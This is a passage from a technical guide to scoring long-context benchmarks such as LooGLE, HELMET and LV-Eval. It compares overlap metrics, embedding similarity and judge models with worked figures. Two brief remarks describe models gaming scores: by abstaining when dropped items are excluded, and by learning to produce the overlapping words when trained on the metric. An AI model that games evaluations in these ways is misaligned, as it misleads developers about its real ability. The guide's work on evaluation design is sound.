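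A tester can treat invalid outputs in four ways, and the choice can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A answers 63 of 100 questions correctly and 27 wrongly. Its other 10 outputs are invalid, but 6 of them contain the right answer in the wrong form. Model B answers 66 correctly and 34 wrongly.

| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score invalid outputs as zero | 63 | 66 |
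| Drop them from the average | 70 | 66 |
| Repair them, then score | 69 | 66 |
| Score as zero and report the rate | 63, with 10% invalid | 66, with 0% invalid |

Scoring them as zero puts model B first. Yen and colleagues defend this for Claude, arguing that following instructions matters in real use. But the score still mixes two abilities, so a developer who sees only the 63 cannot tell which one to work on.

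Dropping the failed items puts model A first, but this choice is the hardest to defend. Models tend to fail on the longest and hardest items, so each model is left with a different and easier test. A model could also raise its score by refusing to answer when its confidence was low.

Repair also puts model A first here, and it comes closest to measuring comprehension as long as the tester sets the rules in advance and applies them to every model. If the tester writes the rules after looking at one model's mistakes, they will favour that model. Another language model doing the repairs may also correct the content.

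Reporting the rate separately takes almost no extra work and lets readers calculate the first two scores. An and colleagues counted invalid outputs in their human study, separately for inputs below and above 4,000 tokens. The number stayed very small for GPT-3.5 but rose sharply on the longer inputs for an open model that its developers had adapted to 16,000 tokens. An average score alone would not have shown why that model did poorly.

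A single benchmark can penalize truncated output in one task and accept it in another. HELMET's judge prompt for question answering assigns an incomplete answer zero for fluency, and the program multiplies fluency by correctness, so a correct answer that is cut off can score zero overall. The judge prompt for summaries allows a cut-off last sentence.

### The same benchmark run with different code

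LOOM-Scope, a toolkit for running long-context benchmarks, has a page on *LooGLE* that lists the toolkit's results for ChatGLM2-6B-32k next to the published ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-4 counts shared sequences of four words.

| Task | Measure | Published | LOOM-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | 5.97 | 24.22 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-4 | 0.00 | 7.91 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-L | 5.82 | 21.00 |
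| Summaries | BERTScore | 73.41 | 72.12 |
| Long-dependency questions | ROUGE-1 | 9.41 | 7.01 |
| Long-dependency questions | ROUGE-4 | 1.93 | 1.81 |
| Long-dependency questions | ROUGE-L | 8.69 | 6.73 |
| Long-dependency questions | BERTScore | 85.78 | 85.80 |

On summaries, ROUGE-1 is four times the published figure, while on long-dependency questions it is about a quarter lower. The page doesn't explain these differences. The scoring code may be one cause, because the word-overlap scores changed a lot while BERTScore barely changed. But the original code found shared four-word sequences in the answers to long-dependency questions and practically none in the summaries. This suggests that the summaries themselves differed between the two runs, perhaps because of the prompt, truncation or the output limit. Running both scoring programs on the same stored outputs would show how much each cause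 contributed.

Yen and colleagues found an even larger difference with ∞Bench. Its original code did not support the Llama 3 models, so they adapted the script it provided for other open models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then scored 2.2% on multiple-choice questions, far below chance. With HELMET's prompts and its program for extracting answers, the same model scored 42.0%. Yen and colleagues give the worked examples in HELMET's prompts as one reason, but the model still scored 36.0% in HELMET without them, so most of the gain came from other changes. With the adapted script, the model also scored only 1.7% on finding a number hidden in a long text, which suggests the run itself had gone wrong. A score below chance, or a failure on a trivial task, is a good reason to read the model's outputs before publishing the scores.

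### Settings to publish with a score

Another tester needs the following to reproduce a score or compare a new one with it:

- the exact version of the model, its context window and the date of the run
- where and to what length the tester cut documents, which tokeniser counted the tokens, and how many items the cut affected
- the full prompt, including any worked examples or length instruction and the position of the question
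- the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether reasoning was on
- the output limit for each task, and the share of outputs that reached it
- the rule for finding the final answer, including what the program does if the marker is missing or appears twice
- the normalisation steps in order, with any special rules for numbers, names and sequences
- the treatment of invalid outputs, and their rate for each task and document length
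- the version of the scoring code, and the raw outputs, so that others can score them again

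## Scoring short answers by word overlap and embedding similarity

After extracting and normalising a model's answer, a program compares it with the reference answer. In the formulas below, *y* is the output, *a* is the reference answer, and |*y*| and |*a*| are their lengths in words.

### The formulas

Exact match and substring match give only 1 or 0:

exact match = 1 if *y* = *a*, otherwise 0

substring match = 1 if *a* appears in *y* as an unbroken run of words, otherwise 0

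Exact match suits answers with a single accepted form, such as a year or the letter of an option. Substring match also accepts a reference answer with other words around it. This suits names and dates inside a sentence, but it also wrongly accepts a response that puts "It was not" before the reference answer.

Token F1 gives partial credit. It starts from the overlap *O*, the number of words that the two texts share:

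*O* = sum over all words *w* of min(count of *w* in *y*, count of *w* in *a*)

precision *P* = *O* / |*y*|, recall *R* = *O* / |*a*|

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*O* / (|*y*| + |*a*|)

Taking the smaller of a word's counts in the model's answer and the reference stops a model from raising its score by repeating the word. Token F1 suits answers of a few words whose wording can vary slightly, but it gives "with" the same weight as a surname.

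ROUGE-L replaces *O* with the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both token F1 and ROUGE-L this way. The two scores usually agree on short answers but differ when the word order changes. For example, "Chueca Goitia, Fernando" gets a token F1 of 1 against "Fernando Chueca Goitia", but a ROUGE-L of 0.67. ROUGE-L is the better choice when word order affects the meaning.

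BLEU comes from machine translation. For each length *n*, it takes *p*ₙ, the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines the shares up to length *N*:

BLEU-*N* = *B* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

where *B* is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − |*a*|/|*y*|) if it is shorter. BLEU rewards long stretches of identical wording. It suits translated passages and is a poor fit for names, because an answer of fewer than four words contains no four-word sequence. Without a correction for this, even a perfect three-word answer has a BLEU-4 of 0.

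METEOR, another translation measure, also matches words with the same stem and synonyms. If *m* words match, and they form *c* unbroken runs, then *P* = *m*/|*y*|, *R* = *m*/|*a*| and, in the original version,

METEOR = [10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*)] · [1 − 0.5(*c*/*m*)³]

The first factor gives recall nine times the weight of precision, so extra words lower the score only slightly. The second lowers the score when the matches are scattered. METEOR suits full sentences that may paraphrase the reference. But a perfect one-word answer scores only 0.5, because *c* = *m* = 1.

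BERTScore compares word vectors, which depend on the surrounding words. For each word (strictly, each token) in one text, the program finds the word in the other text with the most similar vector:

*R* = average over the words of *a* of their highest similarity to any word of *y*

*P* = average over the words of *y* of their highest similarity to any word of *a*

BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

BERTScore measures the similarity of two tokens as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It suits free-form answers that paraphrase the reference. It works poorly when a single name or digit decides whether an answer is right, because two different surnames in the same position have similar vectors.

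### The Picardo question under each metric

The reference answer to the question about Picardo's collaborator has eleven words: "He collaborated with Spanish architect and architectural historian Fernando Chueca Goitia." Consider three outputs:

- **Name only:** "Fernando Chueca Goitia", which is correct.
- **Wrong name:** the reference sentence with "Javier Carvajal" in place of the right name, ten words in all.
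- **Evidence sentence:** the whole sentence of the article that contains the answer, which is correct and has 36 words after normalisation.

| Metric | Name only | Wrong name | Evidence sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substring match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
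| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

In token F1, the name alone has a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/11, while the answer with the wrong name has a precision of 8/10 and a recall of 8/11. The wrong answer scores higher than the name alone on every measure that gives partial credit. The copied evidence scores higher than the wrong answer only on METEOR, and only slightly.

BERTScore would probably have the same problem. As a rough illustration, suppose that identical words have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0.8. The name alone then scores 0.92, the wrong name 0.95 and the evidence sentence 0.90.

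Much of the trouble comes from the reference answer. If the stored answer were just "Fernando Chueca Goitia", the name alone would score 1 on exact match, substring match, token F1 and ROUGE-L, and the wrong name would score 0 on every metric in the table. The evidence sentence would pass substring match, but its token F1 would fall to 0.15. A benchmark can also store several reference answers and keep the best score across them, as *BOS Summary* (2026) does for a set of conversational questions. LooGLE stores one answer per question, and many of these answers are sentences.

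Some graders use a token F1 cut-off to decide whether an answer is correct. With a cut-off of 0.5, the wrong name passes and both correct outputs fail. At 0.3 all three pass, and at 0.8 all three fail. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses 0.8, but first accepts any output that contains the reference answer, so wordy answers can still pass when the reference is short.

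### LooGLE's results on short questions

Li and colleagues scored eight systems from 2023 on the short-dependency questions. The last row counts how many of the 28 pairs of systems each measure ranks in the opposite order from GPT-4, the judge model.

| System | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000-token window | 24.61 | 60.75 | 32.94 | 78.72 | 71.52 |
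| GPT-3.5, 16,000-token window | 22.67 | 60.66 | 32.58 | 87.04 | 66.82 |
| LlamaIndex (retrieval) | 33.37 | 57.08 | 37.17 | 86.58 | 59.61 |
| GPT-4, 8,000-token window | 27.35 | 65.77 | 38.56 | 87.93 | 53.99 |
| LongLLaMa-3B | 19.34 | 41.48 | 23.06 | 85.49 | 29.10 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 14.29 | 20.36 | 13.08 | 87.28 | 23.65 |
| RWKV-4-14B | 8.70 | 26.80 | 13.48 | 83.89 | 19.97 |
| LLaMA2-7B-32K | 0.00 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 66.92 | 2.71 |
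| Pairs against the judge's order | 4 | 4 | 6 | 11 | – |

The word-overlap measures separate the four strongest systems from the four weakest, but they are much less useful for comparing the strongest four. ROUGE-L ranks the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 first, while the judge model ranks it fourth.

The judge's order is more plausible, because the same model should not answer better when it sees less of the text.

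Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the 32,000-token version's longer outputs. Length probably explains part of it, but the scores don't fit length alone. METEOR gives precision little weight, so extra words should lower it less than ROUGE-L, yet it falls by 15% from the 8,000-token version to the 32,000-token version, while ROUGE-L falls by 8%. Extra words might also have scattered the matches, which METEOR penalises, but that would not explain the 32,000-token version's BERTScore of 78.72. RWKV scored higher than that, even though it often repeated itself or the question until it reached the output limit.

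Another possibility is that some outputs were blank or missing when the program computed these scores. If a tenth of them counted as zero, every average would fall by about a tenth. BLEU-1, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the two other ROUGE scores reported by Li and colleagues are all 8 to 10% lower for the 32,000-token version. This is only a guess from published averages, but checking the stored outputs would confirm it or rule it out.

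The judge may also have widened the gap. If it strictly applied its instruction to check for the same meaning, it would reject "Fernando Chueca Goitia" for leaving out that he was a Spanish architect and historian, and accept a longer answer that included this. Extra length could then lower the overlap scores while raising the judge's score. A preference for its own answers is a less likely cause, because the judge that Li and colleagues name for their overview of the results, the 8,000-token GPT-4, scored its own answers well below those of the other version. They compared the judge with human graders only on long-dependency questions, so the size of the gap on short questions remains uncertain.

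### What BERTScore fails to separate

On long-dependency questions, Li and colleagues report a BERTScore of 85.78 for ChatGLM2-6B and 80.16 for the 32,000-token GPT-4, while the judge model scored them 11.50 and 54.09, the opposite order. But in an experiment on input length, they report a BERTScore of 86.07 for the same GPT-4 model with the same 32,000-token input, which would put it just ahead of ChatGLM2. GPT-4's ROUGE-L also differs between the two tables (24.04 and 14.60), although the judge's scores are nearly the same. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

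Whichever figure is right, BERTScore does not capture the difference between the two models. With the higher figure, they are 43 points apart under the judge but only 0.3 points apart on BERTScore. The short questions show the same problem without the conflicting figures. On these, ChatGLM2 scores slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on BERTScore (87.28 to 87.04) but 43 points lower under the judge.

Even unrelated sentences can score above 0.8 on embedding similarity, because the vectors of any two English words in ordinary sentences tend to be fairly similar. Some testers rescale the score as (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *s* is the raw score, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the average score for unrelated sentences. This spreads the numbers out and makes them easier to read, but leaves the ranking of the models unchanged.

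### LV-Eval's keyword metric

Yuan, Ning and colleagues, in *LV-Eval*, a benchmark with texts of up to 256,000 words, tried to repair token F1 instead of replacing it. (This is a different team from the one that measured how models do on their own tests.) Some of their questions come from LooGLE, including 160 of its short-dependency questions. Their method has an annotation stage and two scoring stages:

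1. Annotators mark the keywords in each reference answer.
2. The program calculates what share of the keywords the output contains. Unless the share exceeds 0.4 in English or 0.2 in Chinese, the output scores 0.
3. If the output passes, the program removes uninformative words such as "the", "a" and "of" from both texts and calculates token F1 on the rest.

Yuan and colleagues built the list of uninformative words by hand, choosing from the 100 words in two models' outputs that most often matched the reference answers.

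One of their examples has the reference answer "In the McDonald's participant". The wording is odd because they replaced words in the text and questions so that models could not answer from memory. The wrong output "In the KFC's participant" has a plain F1 of 0.67 but now scores 0 because it lacks the keyword "McDonald's". The output "In the McDonald's outlander" has the same plain F1. It contains the keyword, and removing "in" lowers its score to 0.5.

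The method would also put the answers in the Picardo example in the right order. If the keywords are the three words of the architect's name, the wrong name scores 0. If the list of uninformative words includes "he", "with" and "and", eight words of the reference remain, and the correct name alone scores 6/11, or 0.55. That answer is fully correct, but it would get full marks only if the reference were shorter.

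The thresholds also cause errors. If the keywords are a person's first name and surname, matching either one gives a recall of 0.5, so in English an output that names a sibling with the same surname passes. An output that names the right person only to rule them out also passes. People also have to mark the keywords for every question, though only once per benchmark.

### The ceiling test

Yuan and colleagues tested their metric by estimating the highest score a model should get on a text longer than its context window. ChatGLM3-6B-32k has a 32,000-token window. If the text is 256,000 units long and the key fact is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the model receives the fact 32/256, or 12.5%, of the time. If it cannot answer from memory, it should therefore score no more than about 12.5%. The table gives ChatGLM3-6B-32k's scores on cmrc-mixup, a set of 200 Chinese questions.

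| Length of text | Ceiling | Plain F1 | With keywords | With keywords and word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 100 | 66.49 | 57.67 | 51.21 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 59.99 | 52.18 | 46.34 |
| 64,000 | 50 | 38.71 | 28.92 | 20.71 |
| 128,000 | 25 | 31.76 | 21.07 | 14.16 |
| 256,000 | 12.5 | 26.43 | 15.45 | 8.38 |

Plain F1 gives a score more than twice the ceiling at the longest length. Yuan and colleagues attribute the excess to credit for matching unimportant words. The test is clever because it needs no human grades, but it depends on several assumptions.

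The most doubtful one is about units. LV-Eval measures Chinese texts in characters, but the model's window is measured in tokens, and one token can cover more than one Chinese character. At 1.5 characters per token, the window would hold 48,000 characters and the ceiling at 256,000 would rise to 18.75%. At 2 characters per token, the ceiling would be 25%, almost as high as the plain F1 score. Counting the texts with the model's own tokeniser would remove this doubt.

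The test also assumes that a model scores zero when it has not seen the fact. On another LV-Eval question set, the same model scored 4.96 without any text, even with keywords replaced. If it did as well here on questions whose evidence it missed, the original ceiling of 12.5% would rise to about 17%. If we also assumed 1.5 characters per token, the ceiling would be about 23%, leaving less than 4 points of unexplained excess, and at 2 characters per token there would be no excess.

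Chance matters less, but it limits what the test can show about the improved metric. With 200 questions, the share whose evidence falls inside the window would usually be between 8% and 17%. Plain F1, at 26.43, is well above that range. The keyword stage alone, at 15.45, and the full method, at 8.38, are both inside it, so the test gives no reason to prefer the full method.

A metric can also stay below the ceiling by being too harsh, since one that gave every answer zero would pass. At 16,000 characters the model can see the whole text, yet the full method still lowers its score from 66 to 51. Some of those 15 points may have been for correct answers. Yuan and colleagues do not compare their scores with human grades, which would show which score is more accurate. They also state that cmrc-mixup has no annotated keywords, but then report scores that use them.

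The ceiling test shows that plain F1 might be inflated by a lot, but it cannot show by how much. The stronger argument for the keyword stage is that an answer that gives the wrong name should not score 0.67.

### How often these metrics misgrade newer models

Two larger studies, both using questions on short passages, have compared overlap scores with judgments of whether each answer is right. Their results should also apply to short answers about long documents, because the metrics don't use the document.

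Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight open models from 2023 and 2024 answer questions from four datasets. People marked 1,288 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The correlation with these marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best judge model. Changing the token F1 cut-off helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.45 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 0.24 at 0.8.

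The figure for exact match is probably too low for typical answers. In the sample that people marked, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched the reference exactly. Yet on the full sets of about 1,000 questions, its answers matched exactly 61.0% of the time on one dataset and 34.2% on another, so a random sample should have contained dozens of exact matches. The sample seems to have too many questions on which exact match fails. It also had faulty references for 39 of its original 200 questions, which Ho and colleagues discarded.

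Ho and colleagues' results on the full sets do not have this problem, and they show how much rankings can change with the scoring method. On Quoref, a dataset in which most answers are names, Mixtral 8x7B had 13.9% exact matches and Gemma 2 9B had 53.2%. When the best judge model scored the answers, Mixtral got 81.2% and Gemma got 78.1%. The models had been asked to reason step by step, and Mixtral evidently gave most of its correct answers in a longer form than the reference.

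More recent models have the same problem. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open models, including the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families of 2025. They asked each model to finish with "Final answer:" and the exact words from the passage, then extracted the answer and scored it with ROUGE-L. A large language model labelled every answer correct or incorrect, and people agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 labels they checked across all the tasks.

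| Dataset | Answers that ROUGE-L graded wrongly |
|---|---|
| CoQA | 33.0% |
| SQuAD-v2 | 27.7% |
| HotpotQA | 24.4% |
| DROP | 23.0% |

Nearly all the net error came from understating accuracy. The method scored the 13 models in the Llama-3, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 families 12 to 31 points too low. Failing to find the answer marker caused much of this error for the small Llama models but hardly affected the other two families. Gemma-3 4B almost always used the marker, yet its accuracy was still understated by 30.8 points because it wrote more after the marker than the reference contained.

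Rankings change because models lose different numbers of points, as wordiness differs even between closely related models. Qwen-3 8B lost 29.7 points and the smaller Qwen-3 4B lost 20.2. In the ranking of all 36 models, this moved the 8B model down by an average of 7.2 places and the 4B model up by 7.0. A developer who relied on ROUGE-L to choose between them could easily have picked the wrong one.

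Stricter instructions can lower accuracy. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues required models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on CoQA was 71.3%, compared with 76.5% when the models could reason first and 86.7% when they could answer in any form. These figures come from the labelling model, so the drop reflects worse answers as well as any change in how easy they were to grade.

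Neither study shows much about how often overlap scores accept wrong answers, because a score can understate accuracy overall and still accept some. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) collects examples of such errors from 1,176 question-answer pairs. "June 3, 1943" gets a token F1 of 0.67 against the true birth date, 2 June 1943. In a mathematics question, the reference 2ℤ (the even integers) and the output ℤ₂ (a group with two elements) get a perfect 1.00, because normalisation leaves the same symbols in both. These errors matter most when developers train a model on the score, as the paper discusses, because the model can learn to produce the shared words.

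### Where the simple metrics still work

In a table, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the agreement between exact match and human judgment as "very high". This rating is reasonable for systems that can only copy a span from the passage, or for answers with one possible form, but it is a poor fit for chat models answering in their own words.

An exact match is good evidence that an answer agrees with its reference. In *SanSi* (2026), a judge model accepted all 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly. The judge was given the reference but not the passage, so this result doesn't show whether the references were correct. It does support Ho and colleagues' recommendation to accept exact matches automatically and send only the remaining answers to a judge model. They found that this gave nearly the same scores as judging every answer.

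Overlap scores can also be enough for comparing two versions of one system, provided that both answer in the same style. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the answer as a hint. This raised exact match by 9.5 to 25.6 points and token F1 by 13.0 to 33.7 points, with gains on both for every model, even though exact match was always lower than the judge's accuracy. The style condition matters because a hint or a new round of training can change how a model phrases its answers as well as what it knows. Comparisons between languages need similar care. The same paper splits Chinese and Japanese into characters, so their F1 scores can't be compared with those of other languages.

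For a benchmark like LooGLE, exact match with suitable normalisation is adequate for years, yes-or-no answers and option letters. Substring match works well for names if the reference is just the name and the program checks only the extracted final answer. Token F1 and ROUGE-L help find large differences between systems and flag answers that someone should read, but they are not reliable enough to rank two good models whose answers differ in length. BERTScore is worse at this on LooGLE's own figures. A tester who has only these metrics should at least publish precision and recall separately, along with the average output length, so that readers can see when a low score comes from extra words.

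## Using a language model to judge an answer against the reference

A judge model compares the output with the reference answer by meaning instead of wording. It normally receives the question, the reference answer and the output, but not the document, because rereading a long text for every judgment would take a lot of compute. The judge therefore can't check whether the reference answer is right, or whether extra details in the output are true.

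### Three judge prompts

LooGLE's True/False prompt is the simplest kind. Li and colleagues ask the judge model whether the two answers "are the same or not in semantics", and give no rule for an answer that is partly right, adds something or rounds a number. If a model answers the Barcelona question with "about 1.35 million", the judge could reasonably mark it True or False.

HELMET (Yen et al.) uses a finer scale. The judge scores correctness from 0 to 3 and fluency as 0 or 1, and the final score is the product of the two. A model that names two of Picardo's three projects can get partial credit. Testers should store both scores, because a final score of zero doesn't show whether correctness or fluency was the cause.

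*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer prompt, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The judge must copy the final answer from the response, repeat the reference answer, explain whether the two agree, and then reply yes or no. It may accept an answer that is more precise or wordier than the reference if the additional details are correct, and it may allow a small margin of error in numbers. It must not try to solve the problem itself.

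If an output discusses several names, extracting the answer first makes the judge choose one before comparing it with the reference. Anyone who finds a wrong verdict can also see whether the judge extracted the wrong name or made a mistake in the comparison. The rule about additional details is harder to apply, because a judge without the document has to rely on what it learned in training.

A judge's explanation of its verdict is useful mainly as a record. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 judges with and without reasoning before the verdict, and found that reasoning did not make them more accurate.

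The judge's temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can matter more. Li and colleagues set it to 0 so that GPT-4 would give the same verdict each time. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared judges at temperatures of 1 and 0 on a test with three possible verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.5% at temperature 1 to 57.9% at 0. But o1-mini, a model trained to reason, fell from 60.9% to 31.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 58.7% to 24.0%. On the English questions, DeepSeek-R1 got only 2.7% right at temperature 0. Random guessing would do far better, so most of its outputs were probably missing or unreadable.

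### How well LooGLE's judge agreed with people

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on the four types of long-dependency question, and write that GPT-4 "exhibits high consistency with human evaluation" and has "no bias when scoring". The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Question type | People accept | Judge accepts | Agreement | Kappa | False accepts | False rejects |
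|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 51% | 53% | 77% | 0.54 | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Gathering facts | 29% | 34% | 80% | 0.54 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Timelines | 26% | 25% | 76% | 0.37 | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Calculations | 21% | 29% | 89% | 0.71 | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| Average | 36% | 38% | 80% | 0.57 | 11% | 9% |

Agreement of 80% sounds high, but two graders who both reject most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If people accept a share *h* of the answers and the judge accepts a share *j*, and their verdicts are unrelated, they will agree on a share

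*p*ₑ = *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*)

Kappa compares the actual agreement *p* with this figure:

κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the averages, *p*ₑ = 0.36 × 0.38 + 0.64 × 0.62 = 0.53, so κ = (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.57, which people usually describe as moderate. On timelines, κ is 0.37. GPT-4 agreed with people 76% of the time there, but a judge that replied False to every timeline would have agreed 74% of the time.

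The same figures show which way the judge erred. Let *a* be the share of all answers that the judge accepts and people reject, and *r* the share that the judge rejects and people accept. Then

*a* + *r* = 1 − *p*

*a* − *r* = *j* − *h*

GPT-4 accepted 29% of the calculations, and 21% were correct by the human standard, so *a* − *r* is 8%. Since *a* + *r* is 11%, the false accepts (*a*) are 9.5% and the false rejects (*r*) are 1.5%. About a third of the calculations GPT-4 accepted (9.5 of 29) were therefore wrong by the human standard, and the score it gave was 8 points too high.

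The judge gave timelines a score of 25%, close to the 26% that people gave, but only because its errors cancelled out. It rejected nearly half of the sequences that people accepted. One cause may be that LooGLE's prompt for these questions requires Roman numerals, while the printed reference answer to the Picardo timeline uses ordinary digits. A program that converts the numerals and compares the sequences would avoid this problem.

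GPT-4's verdicts gave a reasonable average across all the long-dependency questions, but they were often wrong on individual answers, and the claim of no bias does not hold for calculations. The size of that bias is uncertain because LooGLE has only about 100 calculation questions. If people marked one answer to each, 1.5% is one or two answers. The published percentages are also rounded to whole numbers, which can shift each error share by up to 0.75 points.

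### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If people mark a random sample of one model's answers, the tester can subtract the judge's net error in the sample from its score on the full set:

corrected score = judge's score − (*a* − *r*)

With LooGLE's calculation figures, this gives 29 − (9.5 − 1.5) = 21%.

To correct the score of a different model, a tester needs the error rates among wrong and correct answers separately. The false-accept rate is *f* = *a* / (1 − *h*), or 9.5/79 = 12.0% for calculations. The false-reject rate is *m* = *r* / *h*, or 1.5/21 = 7.1%. If a model's true accuracy is *t*, the judge's score *J* will be

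*J* = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

and therefore

*t* = (*J* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

The judge gave the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 22.3% on calculations, which the formula corrects to 12.7%. But the formula also corrects the LlamaIndex retrieval system's score from 11.4% to −0.7%, which is impossible. The judge accepted only 2.1% of the calculations from the small open model RWKV, so it can't have wrongly accepted 12% of that model's wrong answers. The judge's error rates evidently depend on which model's answers it is grading. It is more likely to mistakenly accept a plausible number that is slightly off than a repetition of the question. Testers should therefore estimate the rates for each model, or at least for each group of similar models.

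If the judge has the same error rates for two models, it still ranks them correctly on average but understates the gap between them. The true gap is the observed gap divided by 1 − *f* − *m*. With the timeline figures, where *f* is 15.5% and *m* is 48.1%, a 5-point gap in the judge's scores would correspond to a true gap of about 14 points.

A judge that is equally lenient in two conditions would not create a lead for either one. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, gave models either eleven full research papers or passages retrieved from those papers, and had a judge model score the answers. On the 38 questions answerable from the papers, all five models scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-5's lead of 0.05 amounts to two questions, so a couple of wrong verdicts could erase it.

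### Short answers and long texts

A judge can check the name of Picardo's collaborator by comparing two names, but to grade a report of several pages it has to find the important points and the omissions, and decide how much each fault matters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (not the LongBench Pro team) tested judges on both kinds of work in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items from six datasets, and the texts to be judged average about 9,250 tokens. Experts supplied the correct verdicts.

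The next table averages the accuracy of eight judge set-ups, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Max, on the five datasets for which references were available. (One of these, on scientific surveys, has separate verdicts for structure and content.)

| What the judge decides | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a final answer is correct | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| Which Chinese research report is better | 54.5% | 62.6% |
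| Which Chinese or English research report is better | 40.5% | 40.9% |
| Which scientific survey has the better structure | 54.5% | 60.9% |
| Which scientific survey has the better content | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| Which medical review has more insight | 51.6% | 50.3% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised accuracy by 27 points when it checked a final answer, and by at most 8 points on the other tasks. The best judge of final answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 89.2% with the reference. These items came from a set on which strong models had disagreed, so a judge should do better on an ordinary mix of short answers.

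Fan and colleagues tested the intermediate case, in which the judge has a reference but the answers are long. LFQA-E contains 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions from exams and an online forum. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and two responses of a few hundred words, and decides which response is better or whether they are tied. Three people with doctorates matched the expert labels 79.9% of the time. GPT-5 matched them 62.5% of the time and GPT-4o 57.5%, only 5 points more than a simple word-overlap score. Model judges would do better on typical pairs, because Fan and colleagues chose responses of similar quality. The model judges also rarely recognised ties. Even the best at this, GPT-4o, found only 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. A tester who relies on such verdicts could report a difference between two models that are equally good.

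Judging is also hard when the judge has the source text. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 pairs of responses, either answers or summaries, with the source text but no reference answer. In its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, a judge must pick the better response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. Accuracy fell as the responses grew longer. With sources of more than about 1,000 tokens, six strong judges averaged 64% on responses of up to 32 tokens and 21% on those above 256.

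Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether judges that chose correctly had used the right criterion. Requiring the right criterion lowered the judges' scores by about 20 points on average. This figure is a rough estimate because GPT-4o may have misjudged some explanations, but it shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence that a judge understood the fault.

Judging the reasoning as well as the answer is harder still. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents LRBench, a benchmark of more than 100,000 annotated examples of reasoning about medical, legal and academic-review texts. The labels mark violations of six principles, such as logical correctness and consistency with the facts. Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges struggled to find subtle errors in long contexts. Judge-R1, which they trained to search in several rounds before deciding, did better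 than judges that answered in one step.

The results for checking final answers are the most relevant of these to LooGLE's short-dependency questions. The poor results on long reports are a reason to keep reference answers short and to split a long answer into separate points before grading it.

### Padded and fluent answers

ContextualJudgeBench includes pairs of answers that are equally complete and faithful to the source, but one contains unnecessary material. In the question-answering pairs, the concise answer averages 116 tokens and the padded one 281. When shown each pair in both orders, o1 chose the concise answer both times in only 15.3% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 12.9%. Both figures are below chance, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a preference for longer answers contributed.

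Judge models can also give high scores to broad responses that barely address the question. In one LongJudgeBench item, a user asks how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The response is about 12,000 tokens long but has only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87.

For short answers, the best protection is to extract the final answer and have the judge grade only that. A tester can also plant padded wrong answers among the real outputs, such as one that names Javier Carvajal Ferrer and adds an accurate paragraph about Picardo's career. If the judge accepts this more often than the wrong name alone, the padding is affecting its verdicts. When Xu and colleagues told judges exactly which criterion to apply, overall accuracy rose slightly, with the largest gains on conciseness and on recognising when a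 refusal was correct.

### Favouring models from the same family

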